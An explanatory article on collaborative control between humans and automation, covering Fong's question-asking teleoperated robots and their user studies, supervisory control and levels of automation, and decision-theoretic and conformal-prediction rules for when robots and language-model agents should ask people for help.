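# Collaborative control theory for human-automation teams

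## What is collaborative control, and what is it for?

In collaborative control, a human and a machine both contribute to perception, decision or action, and either may ask the other for help. In the more familiar arrangement, a person gives orders and a machine carries them out. Engineers have used the term "collaborative control" since the late 1990s, first for mobile robots that a person drives remotely, then for networks of workers, companies and software, and more recently for flight crews with automated members.

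In *Robot as Partner*, the roboticists Fong, Thorpe and Baur explain the idea with a robot that is driving forward when its distance sensors return conflicting readings, so it cannot tell whether something is blocking its path. Under a conventional design, the robot has three choices. It can wait for the path to clear, perhaps indefinitely, look for a way around, which may waste time and power, or ignore the conflict and drive on, which might wreck it. Under collaborative control, it can also send its operator a camera image and ask for an opinion. The operator may see at once that the "obstacle" is, say, tall grass, and tell the robot to drive through.

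Driving a robot in this way is a form of teleoperation, which Sheridan (1989) describes as extending a person's ability to sense and handle things by connecting the person, through a communication channel, to artificial sensors and actuators (motors and other devices that move things). The robot also has some automation, which is usually defined as a machine performing a function that a human used to perform. A robot that brakes for obstacles has taken over one of the driver's functions, and perhaps little else.

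Both kinds of driving run through a control loop, the cycle of observing a process, deciding, acting on it and observing the result. When the operator steers by hand-controller and video screen, the operator closes the loop, so the vehicle drives only as well as the operator's skill and the radio link allow. When the robot steers itself around rocks, its computer closes the loop. Conflicting sensor readings break the loop at the observing stage. By answering the robot's question, a person can repair that stage while the robot keeps deciding and driving, though the person can take over those as well.

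### Sharing a task and taking turns at it

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced the field's terms for two ways of dividing work between a human and a computer. In shared control, both work on the same task at the same time, while in traded control they work on it at different times.

Modern cars use both shared and traded control (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, is traded control because the driver hands over control of the speed and later takes it back. A steering system that applies guiding torques to the wheel while the driver keeps hold of it is shared control. A driver can use both systems at once. Control can also be traded without the driver's consent, as when emergency braking switches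 itself on and overrides the driver.

De Winter and colleagues complain that people, including experts, say "shared control" for any imperfect automation that still needs a human. They use the term more strictly, requiring both partners to act together within one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone in the right conditions. A collision warning doesn't qualify, because the system only advises and the driver alone acts. By the same reasoning, the robot's question doesn't qualify either, because the human advises and the robot acts. Fong and colleagues nevertheless credit their design with "dynamic, fine-grained sharing of control", using the term in the looser sense. Their example is closer to trading control in very small pieces, since the human takes over a single act of perception and hands the task straight back.

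### Supervisory control

Collaborative control is usually compared with supervisory control, in which a human sets goals for an automated controller, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much of the work that defined supervisory control, and its early applications included undersea vehicles. In the 1970s, deep-water work was pushing divers to their limits, mud and darkness hampered the cameras on remote vehicles, and nobody could build a robot that would do varied repair work unaided. The practical solution seemed to be to add a modest computer to the vehicle and keep a person for the planning and the harder decisions.

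A manipulator system under development at MIT late in that decade shows how this worked. To have a nut unscrewed, the operator placed the arm on it, recorded the position and pressed buttons to enter a short string of commands. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and tugged. If the tug met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. If it met less, the nut was free. The computer ran this loop on its own while the operator watched, and the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

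Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. In the nut example, planning is working out the sequence of moves, programming is pressing the buttons, and learning might mean editing the stored commands before the next job. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines supervisory control more briefly, as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

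The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The supervisor must also notice when the robot is badly suited to a situation. If the supervisor doesn't, Fong and colleagues point out, the robot can only carry on performing poorly or stop.

### Ten levels of automation

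Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, running from full human control to full machine control. It helped designers think about machines that had some of the benefits of autonomy without being fully autonomous. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives. The computer narrows the set at level 3, recommends one option at level 4, and carries out its recommendation if the human approves at level 5. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts by itself. Afterwards, it always reports to the human at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything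 and ignores the human.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. The robot with the conflicting sensors, for example, can drive well but cannot tell what it is driving towards.

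Even so, the robot's question doesn't clearly fit anywhere on the scale. Level 5 is closest, because there the computer also asks the human something and waits. But at level 5 the computer has already found an answer and is asking permission to act on it. The robot asks because it has no answer and needs the human's perception and judgement, which a scale of who decides and who reports doesn't cover.

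### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the right to give a command that takes effect, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. In ordinary driving one person has both, so they are easy to confuse.

Authority and responsibility nearly separated in a surveillance test that *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes. A robot near a door detected motion, sent the operator a picture with the moving area marked, and asked whether this was an intruder, adding that it would follow him if the answer was yes. According to the paper, the human then became responsible for deciding whether there was an intruder and whether the robot should follow. But the paper also says the robot need not always wait. If no answer comes within some period, the intelligent course might be to start following and continue until the human tells it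 to stop. Suppose the robot does this and the "intruder" turns out to be a colleague. The robot had the authority, because its command took effect, but it cannot answer to anyone for the mistake. The person who was slow to reply can, and so can whoever decided that the robot could proceed without a reply.

Designers normally set the bounds of a machine's authority in advance. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use this partly to distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation may have considerable latitude, but only in settings and conditions that its designer or operator has already fixed. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions. They concede that the distinction depends partly on the observer, because both kinds of machine run on algorithms.

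One example is a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot with his life but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced his human wingman on a dangerous mission. In both cases, his survival depends on sophisticated machine decisions. He can easily check that the autopilot holds the heading and altitude he set, but with the drone he has to give up control and believe that it will help him when he needs it. Much of the research on collaborative control concerns machines like the drone, or machines at least partway to being like it.

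### Three theories that use the name

The first version of collaborative control, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, is a model of teleoperation. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, 1999) presents the robot as a peer that makes requests of the human, and treats the human as an imprecise and limited source of information, planning and capability, much like any other noisy part of the system. The goal is to make up for the gaps in a robot's autonomy without keeping a person constantly at the controls. Fong's slides on his thesis work, *Collaborative Control*, list the faults of the older arrangement: a human in the loop cannot do anything else, and a robot may have to stand idle until orders arrive. He wanted vehicles that would perform well on planetary surfaces and battlefields, over poor communication links, whatever the skill of the operator. Another motive was the American military's hope of having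 one operator control several robots. The design uses a dialogue of short messages, with rules for choosing which question reaches the human.

Shimon Nof, an industrial engineer at Purdue University, and his colleagues developed Collaborative Control Theory (CCT), which covers much more than a robot and its driver. It grew out of e-Work, Nof's term in *Design of effective e-Work* (2003) for productive activity by people, robots and autonomous systems that are spread across one or more organisations and work together through computers and communication networks. Nof's premise is that electronic business, remote medicine and similar activities will fall short of their promise if the work underneath them is badly designed. He points to employees' frustration with the large information systems that companies installed to simplify their jobs. By 2007 the theory had six design principles, ranging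 from planning who does what to deciding when a firm should leave an alliance. According to Nof (2007), in *Collaborative control theory for e-Work, e-Production, and e-Service*, their common purpose is to augment the work and achievements of humans and enable organisations to accomplish their goals.

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), researchers at MIT and the American space agency NASA, study the safety of collaborative control in their presentation *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. In aviation, a human using an ordinary autopilot sets a goal, supervises and intervenes, while the automation controls only the aircraft. Members of a human crew also settle their roles, change who has authority over what, and coordinate while their control loops interlock. Engineers now want machines to take part in the same way, for example in airliners with a single pilot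 or in formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Kopeikin and colleagues argue that existing models of teamwork concentrate on performance and give little help in finding hazards. They aim to develop a rigorous method for analysing the safety of such systems and guiding their design, and they begin by defining nine kinds of interaction between controllers.

These are three separate theories with different goals, and they define the collaborators differently. Fong's model always involves a human and a robot, while CCT and the systems-theoretic account also cover machines working with other machines, without a person involved. The purpose of Fong's design is to let a robot question its operator, which would be only one of many possible interactions in CCT and the systems-theoretic account.

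The difference between Nof's and Fong's work can matter to a designer, who would get contradictory advice about whether to involve people in conflicts if he treated the two as one theory. One of Nof's principles favours software that detects and settles conflicts among collaborators with as little human involvement as possible, on the ground that the cost otherwise grows without limit as errors and conflicts multiply. Fong's robot takes a conflict between two range sensors straight to a human. Both approaches may be sound, since a disagreement between partners in a supply network is different from one between sensors.

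## How does a robot that questions its operator work?

Fong, Thorpe and Baur set four requirements for a robot that questions its operator in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*. The robot must be self-aware, meaning only that it can detect its own limits and the human's, and can tell when to ask for help and when to solve a problem alone. It must be self-reliant, avoiding hazards and monitoring its own condition, because the human may be busy or may answer wrongly. The system must support two-way dialogue. It must also adapt to different operators, so that people mostly get questions they can answer.

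Self-awareness is probably the hardest of these to build. If a module classifies a rock as grass with high confidence, it has no conflict to report, so it sends the operator no question and the operator never gets the chance to correct the mistake.

### From a problem to a question

The working system used Pioneer mobile robots, which carried sonar and a colour camera. The operator used an interface called PdaDriver on a pocket computer. They could set the robot's speed directly or mark waypoints (points for the robot to pass through) on a map or a camera image. Safeguards on the robot could halt it when they detected danger, whatever the operator had commanded.

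When a module cannot solve a problem, it sends a question to the QueryManager, along with any data that might help, such as a picture. The QueryManager is a program that decides which questions reach the human.

The human and the robot communicate through a set of about thirty messages. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2001), in *Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation*, give examples of each kind. The human can command the robot to follow a path, or ask "Where are you?" and get a map in reply. The robot can report that it failed to complete a task and why, or send an image and ask how dangerous the scene is, to which the human might answer "8". The designers left out natural language and limited the messages to driving and the task at hand. In a version with ten questions, every answer was yes, no or a number, so the robot never had to interpret a sentence.

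The robot asks safeguard queries, which concern safety, and task queries, which concern the job. In a safeguard query, the robot might report that it has stopped because it might roll over, and ask the human to come and help. The question about the intruder was a task query. Another came from RockFinder, a module built to try out joint exploration of a planet's surface. RockFinder searched for objects of a certain colour, and when it found one, the robot sent a picture, asked whether the object was a rock, and offered to stay there if it was. Colour matching is a crude way to find rocks, but it was good enough to choose which pictures a person should look at.

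### Choosing a question for the person at the controls

Several modules or robots may produce questions at the same moment, but the human can deal with only one at a time. The QueryManager therefore arbitrates between them. It stores incoming questions in order of priority and discards each one when its expiry time passes. Each question also specifies how accurate and how expert the person answering should be. When the operator signals that he is free, the program filters out the questions that don't suit him and presents the most urgent of the rest.

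To do this, the program needs a model of the user. Fong and colleagues described people by accuracy, expertise and query interval, which indicates how often someone can take a question. They defined three stereotypes and assigned the values in advance rather than measuring them for each person. A novice scores 30 for accuracy and 30 for expertise, a scientist 50 and 100, and an expert 100 for both. The query interval is 60 for a novice, 30 for a scientist and zero for an expert, whom the robot may question at any time.

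The table below shows the accuracy and expertise that six of the robot's ten questions require. The last column assumes that a person qualifies if they score at least the required value on both.

| The robot's question, in short | Accuracy required | Expertise required | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I drive through (image)? | 50 | 50 | Scientist, expert |
| Is this a rock (image)? | 0 | 50 | Scientist, expert |
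| Motors stalled: can you come and help? | 0 | 0 | Anyone |
| Motion control is off: shall I enable it? | 50 | 0 | Scientist, expert |
| Stopped for collision danger: disable safeguards? | 100 | 0 | Expert |
| Stopped for high temperature: what should the safety level be? | 0 to 100 | 0 | Depends on the situation |

A low accuracy requirement means that the robot will accept any response, while a high one marks a setting that is critical to its survival. A high requirement makes sense for switching off the collision safeguards. It is stranger that a novice doesn't qualify to answer "Can I drive through?", the question about the tall grass, since recognising grass takes no training in robotics. The same paper reports that even a novice can help make up for a robot's poor sensing. *Advanced Interfaces*, however, describes collaborative control as most suitable for operators with some expertise,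 and the numbers in the table fit that view better.

Fong and colleagues concede that choosing the attributes and assigning the right values to each question is difficult, and that doing so adds considerable complexity when there are many tasks. They also rate expertise with a single score, which does not distinguish a skilled pilot from a geologist. They say a practical system would need more attributes to send each question to the right specialist.

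### What the robot does with the answer

In Fong's thesis plan, the robot decides when to follow, modify or ignore human advice. With the user model, it can place more confidence in an accurate person's reply to a safety-critical question and weigh a novice's reply against other information. The papers describe this weighing in general terms, without a formula. The plan left open how to cope with outdated or irrelevant advice and how the system should decide what action to take.

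The human operator still sets the higher-level strategy, deciding where the robots should go and why. Each robot works out how to get there safely. It may refuse to drive off a ledge on the way to its target, but it may not choose a different target.

The operator may not always answer the robot's questions. Fong intended the robot not to depend on a quick answer. According to Fong and colleagues, a failure to respond, deliberate or not, can raise the robot's level of autonomy. One reason for allowing this is that an operator may have to attend to a single robot for a long time, which would otherwise leave the other robots waiting for replies.

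Fong's slides include a question designed to work even if the human doesn't answer. A stuck robot announces that it will start wandering at random in ten seconds unless the human objects, and the screen counts down. Unlike the robot's ordinary questions, this one fits clearly at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, where the robot acts unless the human vetoes the action in time.

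When its autonomy rises, the robot has more freedom to act but is no better at recognising grass. It must be self-reliant because it has to act on the same poor information that made it ask, possibly with nobody watching. Some safeguards instead keep the robot halted until the human replies, so if an operator ignores a question, the robot may carry on or stay still.

### Tests with one operator and two robots

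In one of the first trials, the researchers put a cardboard cat in a robot's path in an office. The sonar detected an obstacle, so the robot stopped, sent the human a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The human said yes, and the robot continued without delay.

In a more demanding outdoor test, one operator drove two robots past moving and fixed hazards on a reconnaissance task that soldiers would normally perform. Nobody had explored the area beforehand, so the operator marked waypoints and relied on each robot's safeguards to deal with whatever lay between them. At times the safety modules on both robots sent questions at the same time, and the QueryManager directed the operator to the more urgent one.

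Both robots determined that they had reached safety limits and asked the operator about them. Engineers normally fix such limits in advance, but Fong and colleagues point out that a system must sometimes run beyond its design limits, for example on a combat mission where losing the robot is acceptable if it achieves the goal. Their model leaves strategy to the human, including how much risk a mission justifies.

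The paper concludes that dialogue helps an operator switch attention from one robot to another, and that a single bit of information is often enough to get a robot out of trouble. The test shows that arbitration can work on real robots outdoors. But the paper gives no completion times, error counts or workload scores, and describes no run in which an operator drove the two robots without their questions, so we cannot tell whether the questions made one person better at handling two robots.

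### Eight volunteers and their reactions

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) studied how people react to a robot's questions. Eight volunteers, six men and two women, each spent about an hour driving a Pioneer2-AT robot around a cluttered research laboratory in Lausanne. None had prior knowledge of collaborative control, but three had experience of remote driving. The researchers used a questionnaire to divide them into novices, who were to explore the room, and experts, who first had to drive through a narrow doorway.

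The team used contextual inquiry, a structured interview conducted while the person works. An experimenter took notes and repeatedly asked questions like "Why are you doing that?" To provoke questions from the robot, they fed it false sensor data, such as a high temperature, and secretly used a remote emergency stop to stall its motors. They had considered measuring workload instead, but thought that researchers can rarely tell from numbers how operators learn to use a system.

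At the same scripted moment in each session, the robot stopped because of a simulated rise in temperature and asked what the safety level should be, giving 21°C as the current figure. The experimenters told all the volunteers that the temperature might keep rising and that the robot would suggest only values it considered safe. The paper names the volunteers after Star Trek characters. Chakotay and Janeway set the level as high as they could, while Worf raised it slightly and expected the robot to ask again later.

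Fong and colleagues attribute the difference to personal preference, since some people are willing to trust the robot to do the right thing and others want to be kept informed. Preference may be part of the reason, but Janeway said she was setting the level really high "so I won't be bothered again". It would therefore be a mistake for the robot to treat her answer as a judgement about safe temperatures.

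#### Too many questions

Other volunteers also tired of the questions. Picard was trying to drive through a narrow passage when the temperature rose, and the robot asked him in quick succession about the safety level, whether it could drive through, and how fast it should go. He called the messages annoying and ignored the robot until it would not move without an answer.

The question about battery power was particularly irritating. A safeguard halted the robot whenever the voltage fell below a threshold, but the voltage fluctuates as the robot drives, especially when it turns on the spot. The robot could therefore ask the same question several times until the voltage settled. Neelix compared the questions to spam and began to assume that a blinking light meant the same question again. He might have been right most of the time, but the light blinked the same way for important questions.

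The QueryManager made this worse because its filter was stateless and kept no record of what the robot had just asked. Fong and colleagues suggested a dialogue system that takes timing and the user's preferences into account. The safeguard itself was probably also partly at fault. Averaging the voltage over a few seconds before comparing it with the threshold might have removed many of the repeated questions without changing the dialogue.

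#### Questions nobody saw

Some questions went unanswered because the volunteers missed them. To reply, a user had to notice the blinking indicator, press it and enter an answer, and could not drive while pressing or answering. Some people stopped what they were doing as soon as a question appeared. Others put questions off for long periods, particularly when steering through a tight space, and questions with a time limit expired before they answered. Janeway learned after her session that she had missed several, and said she would have answered at once if she had noticed the indicator.

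Three volunteers noticed that questions were disappearing. When the experimenters reminded them that the robot kept a log, all three checked it immediately but rarely went back to it. A more insistent signal might not help, because interruptions also cause mistakes.

#### What the volunteers believed about the robot

The experimenters told most people only that the robot might ask questions from time to time, and several guessed at the rest. Janeway assumed that a question from the robot was probably urgent, which was not always true. Spock, a professor of computer science, assumed that a new command would cancel any pending questions, so he couldn't understand why the robot often refused to obey him.

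After the robot reported that its motors had stalled, Spock complained that he had no priority over questions and that "The robot seems to decide how to use me." Fong and colleagues reply that the robot keeps control of the dialogue only when it is unable to function. They add that "unable to function" can be subjective, and that less clear-cut cases need a way to decide whether the human or the robot should have control. Spock's complaint described the system fairly well, since the model treats the human as a resource for the robot.

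The volunteers could also ask the robot how it was, how the current command was going and what state the system was in, but hardly anyone did, and only Janeway did so more than once. Odo said he expected the robot to raise anything important itself. The researchers concluded that it may be enough for the human to give commands and the robot to ask questions. This seems premature, because relying on the robot in this way is safe only if it recognises everything important, and a robot that could do that would have much less need of an operator.

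#### Benefits, and a useful trick

Novices said the dialogue greatly helped them understand the problems the robot ran into. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they tired of answering, but said it kept them aware of what the system was doing. Neelix found the questions useful but wanted more detail. The camera image that came with "Can I drive through?" didn't always show what the robot was asking about, and he needed to know where it planned to drive.

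Fong and colleagues report that two volunteers also learned to exploit that question. They noticed that the robot asked it whenever it was in a tight spot, so they drove up to a narrow opening on purpose, waited for the question and said yes. The others never discovered the trick and couldn't get the robot through tight passages. This is the clearest case in the study of a human and a robot managing together what the robot couldn't manage alone. The others may not have had the chance to learn the trick, because if the study used the values in the table above, the novices would never have seen the question.

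### How far the study goes

The researchers justified using only eight people by citing earlier work that found a small number of users can reveal most usability problems. That is a reasonable defence of their list of problems, since a few irritated volunteers were enough to show that repeated questions can drive people to stop answering.

The study cannot show how often this would happen, or whether collaborative control improves driving. Nobody drove the same robot without its questions, so there is nothing to compare the results with. All eight participants reached what the researchers judged a high level of skill by the end of the hour, but they might have done so without the questions. Any comparison between novices and experts is also limited, because it splits eight people into two smaller groups that had different tasks.

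The method may also have affected the finding about fatigue. The volunteers answered questions from an experimenter as well as from the robot, some of the robot's problems were staged, and no session lasted long enough to show whether people get used to the questions. An operator working alone with a robot that had fewer problems might tire less, although an eight-hour shift might be more tiring than the sessions were.

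Fong originally planned to study human performance by measuring workload and usability under different communication links. One possible test was to have people drive a course while distracted by the video game Doom. The published study took a different approach, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't guarantee that dialogue is always beneficial. They call for controlled experiments comparing collaborative control with direct control, for instance by measuring how well the operator performs a second task at the same time. *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* makes the stronger claim that partnership made teleoperation easier and more productive, but its demonstrations are too slight to establish this.

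### Limits that the designers recognised

A system like this is hard to verify. Fong and colleagues warn that errors and failures become harder to reproduce because control and information flow differently from one moment to the next. A fault might depend on which stereotype the system had assigned to the operator, what else was in the queue, and whether a question expired while the operator was steering. This variability also makes hazards harder to find in advance.

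A second limit is the number of robots. One operator may be able to handle two robots, but might not be able to help each one individually when there are many. The researchers suggest having robots work in formation so that the human can deal with them as a group, or letting the human assist only certain modules. Arbitration doesn't solve the problem, because it orders questions without reducing their number. As robots are added, more questions will expire in the queue and more robots will have to proceed on their own judgement. One proposal was to select questions by how much information the answer would provide, which requires a formal rule for when asking is worthwhile.

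The designers also say that each partner needs an accurate model of what the other can do and how it will go about a task. The robot's model of the human was just three numbers that stayed the same throughout a session, so a novice who became skilled within the hour still counted as a novice, and an expert who grew annoyed and answered carelessly still scored 100 for accuracy. The humans' models of the robot were no better, as Spock's confusion about pending questions showed. Fong and colleagues recommended giving users some training in why and when the robot asks questions, and in what happens to unanswered ones.

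## When should a machine stop and ask?

Asking has drawbacks even when the answer is useful. The robot stands still while it waits, and the operator has to leave other work. A needless question also adds to the fatigue that Fong and colleagues observed, and the operator may not answer the next one. A designer can treat asking as an action like driving on or going round, and have the machine ask when the drawbacks of asking are smaller than those of the other actions.

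### What an answer is worth

A machine should ask a question when the value of the information is greater than the cost of asking. That value is the expected cost of the best action without an answer, minus the expected cost of the best action with one, where expected cost is the average cost of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, analysts typically measure the value in money. Where attitudes to risk matter, they have defined it as a gain in expected utility (utility measures how much someone values an outcome) or as the most a person should pay for the answer.

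Suppose a robot has stopped in front of something that may be rock or tall grass. The numbers here are invented. The robot estimates a 0.3 probability that the obstacle is solid. The penalty is 100 for hitting a solid obstacle, 20 for a detour, 5 for asking, and 0 for driving through grass.

If the robot doesn't ask, the average loss is 30 (0.3 × 100) for driving on and 20 for the detour, so it should take the detour. If it asks an operator who is always right, it takes the detour only in the 30% of cases where the obstacle is solid, and the average loss falls to 6 (0.3 × 20). The answer is worth 20 − 6 = 14. Asking adds a loss of 5, for a total of 11, which is still well below 20.

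Now suppose the operator is right only 80% of the time. He says "solid" in 38% of cases (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and the robot takes the detour. He says "clear" in the other 62%, and the robot drives on. In 6% of all cases (0.3 × 0.2), he says "clear" when the obstacle is solid, and the robot hits it. The average cost is 0.38 × 20 + 0.06 × 100 = 13.6, or 18.6 including the 5 for asking. Asking is still the best choice, but it now saves 1.4 instead of 9. If the operator were right less than about 76% of the time, the robot would do better to take the detour without asking.

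The operator may also fail to reply. The robot then still incurs the cost of asking and must act on what it knew before. The table below shows the average total cost, assuming that the robot learns nothing about the obstacle from silence. If a figure is above 20, the robot should not have asked.

| Chance of no reply | Perfect operator, detour if no reply | 80% operator, detour if no reply | 80% operator, drive on if no reply |
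|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 10% | 12.4 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| 25% | 14.5 | 20.2 | 22.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 21.8 | 26.8 |

With the fallible operator, asking is no longer worthwhile once about 22% of questions go unanswered. That limit drops to about 9% if the robot treats silence as permission to drive on. If a design gives the robot more freedom when no reply comes, it should therefore make the robot take its safest option.

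By the same calculation, a robot with a perfect operator should ask when it estimates the probability of a solid obstacle at between about 6% and 75%. It should drive on below that range and take the detour above it. With the 80% operator, the range shrinks to between about 13% and 34%. If the operator is busy and interrupting him carries a penalty of 15, the robot should not ask even a perfect operator, because his answer saves only 14.

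### Doing nothing, asking or acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out thresholds for when a program should act, ask or do nothing. He did this for LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to make an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

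The thresholds come from six outcomes, since the program can do nothing, ask or act, and the user either wants the service or doesn't. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, so asking is better than acting if the user doesn't want the service, but it only delays him if he does. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that he wants the service, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which the best option changes. They vary with circumstances, so if the user is absorbed in another task, which makes an unwanted action worse, the program should require a higher probability before it acts.

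If its question went unanswered, Horvitz's program waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then withdrew. It also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading, because a study of several users had shown that they preferred a longer pause with longer messages.

LookOut asked people about their own wishes, which they are rarely wrong about. A remote driver judging an obstacle from a blurred picture may often be wrong, so a robot's calculation must also include the operator's accuracy. Kaupp and Makarenko (2008), in *Decision-theoretic human-robot communication*, used the value of information to decide when a robot should question its operator during a navigation task. In their user study, the system beat conventional teleoperation on performance, workload and usability. Early tests of robot questions lacked this comparison with direct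 control. However, the study compared complete systems, so some of the improvement may come from parts other than the rule for asking.

A rule that evaluates one question at a time can also miss easier ways for the robot to get the information, such as driving a little closer and looking again. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion* (2018) describes a robot that searches for a target and plans its movements and its questions to people together, more than one step ahead.

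### Asking when more than one plan survives

All these calculations need a reliable probability. That became harder to supply when engineers began to plan robots' actions with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can turn "place the bowl in the microwave" into a plan, but it may assign a high probability to a wrong one. If there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal, choosing the metal one could start a fire.

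*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offered a statistical alternative called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains one plan, the robot carries it out, but if it contains more, the robot shows them to a person and asks which is right.

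The language model first writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence. To calibrate the system beforehand, the researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For each scenario they subtracted the model's confidence in the right option from 1, so a high score means the model did badly.

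They then ranked the scores and chose a cut-off. If ε is the failure rate that the user will tolerate and N is the number of examples, the basic method uses the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cut-off. For 400 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, that is the 341st lowest score. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. In another invented example, a cut-off of 0.8 would keep every option with a confidence of 0.2 or more. The robot would ask if its confidence was 0.6 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, but would heat the plastic bowl without asking if the figures were 0.9 and 0.05.

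The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples. The score of its right option is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the cut-off at most 15% of the time. This limit holds on average over many calibration sets. Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that with 99% confidence the guarantee also holds for the single set that a robot would use.

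The method does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. A poor model gives the right options low confidence during calibration, which loosens the cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, the planner still met its target but asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

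Longer tasks needed an extension because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are no longer independent examples. To make the guarantee cover a whole sequence, the researchers treated the sequence as one example and scored it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

#### How often the robot asked

In simulated table-top tasks with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the five rival methods. In 50 trials with a real arm sorting toy food and a target of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks, against 38% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo asked at 58% of steps. Simple Set, a rival method that added up the model's raw confidences until they passed the target, asked at 72% and produced correct plans at the same rate as KnowNo.

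Even so, the KnowNo robot asked at least one question in 92% of those trials. Someone who has to stand by for nearly every job, and still sees a quarter of them fail, has not gained much freedom. How far the method can reduce the number of questions depends on the underlying model. PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 are now old, and a better model should need less help for the same guarantee.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions that may not hold for a working robot. New scenarios must resemble those used for calibration, the text describing the scene to the model must be correct, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it misjudged or mishandled some of the objects. The person must also answer every question from the robot correctly. The operator in the calculation above, who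 is right 80% of the time and barely worth asking, would therefore void the guarantee.

### Agents built on language models

The same problem has since come up for software agents, which are programs that use language models to take actions such as running code, booking flights or sending messages. A request like "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget and the time of day, which an agent can't work out however intelligent it is.

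In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold, including Ren and colleagues' KnowNo. They object that someone must tune the threshold for every task, and that it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The second objection seems fair, because KnowNo applies the same tolerated failure rate to putting a block in the wrong place as to putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

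Their own agent uses the value of information. The language model estimates how likely each possible intention of the user is, simulates the answers to each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking it, and acts when no question's value exceeds its penalty. In one test, the agent had to guess one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, it asked more questions before diagnosing a disease than before guessing an animal.

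In 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost, this agent matched or beat the best tuned rival. The table gives its average reward on the mixed guessing task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost of each question | Best tuned rival | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asks) | −0.96 |

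The competing methods had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best. Still, in the last row the agent would have done better by never asking. It probably overestimated the value of the answers, which is the mistake that most annoys people. Dong and colleagues also chose the questions from a prepared list and applied the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first. Real users may find the tenth much more burdensome.

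#### Asking about the right thing

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that models tend to fall back on safe, generic questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty. Its proposed method lets an agent ask only when the answer should both narrow down the user's goal and improve the agent's next use of its software tools.

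*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which facts matter. In its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or blending ingredients, an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver computes the regret, the loss the safest plan could still suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. Unlike the value of information, this measure needs no probabilities, because it depends only on the worse of the two cases.

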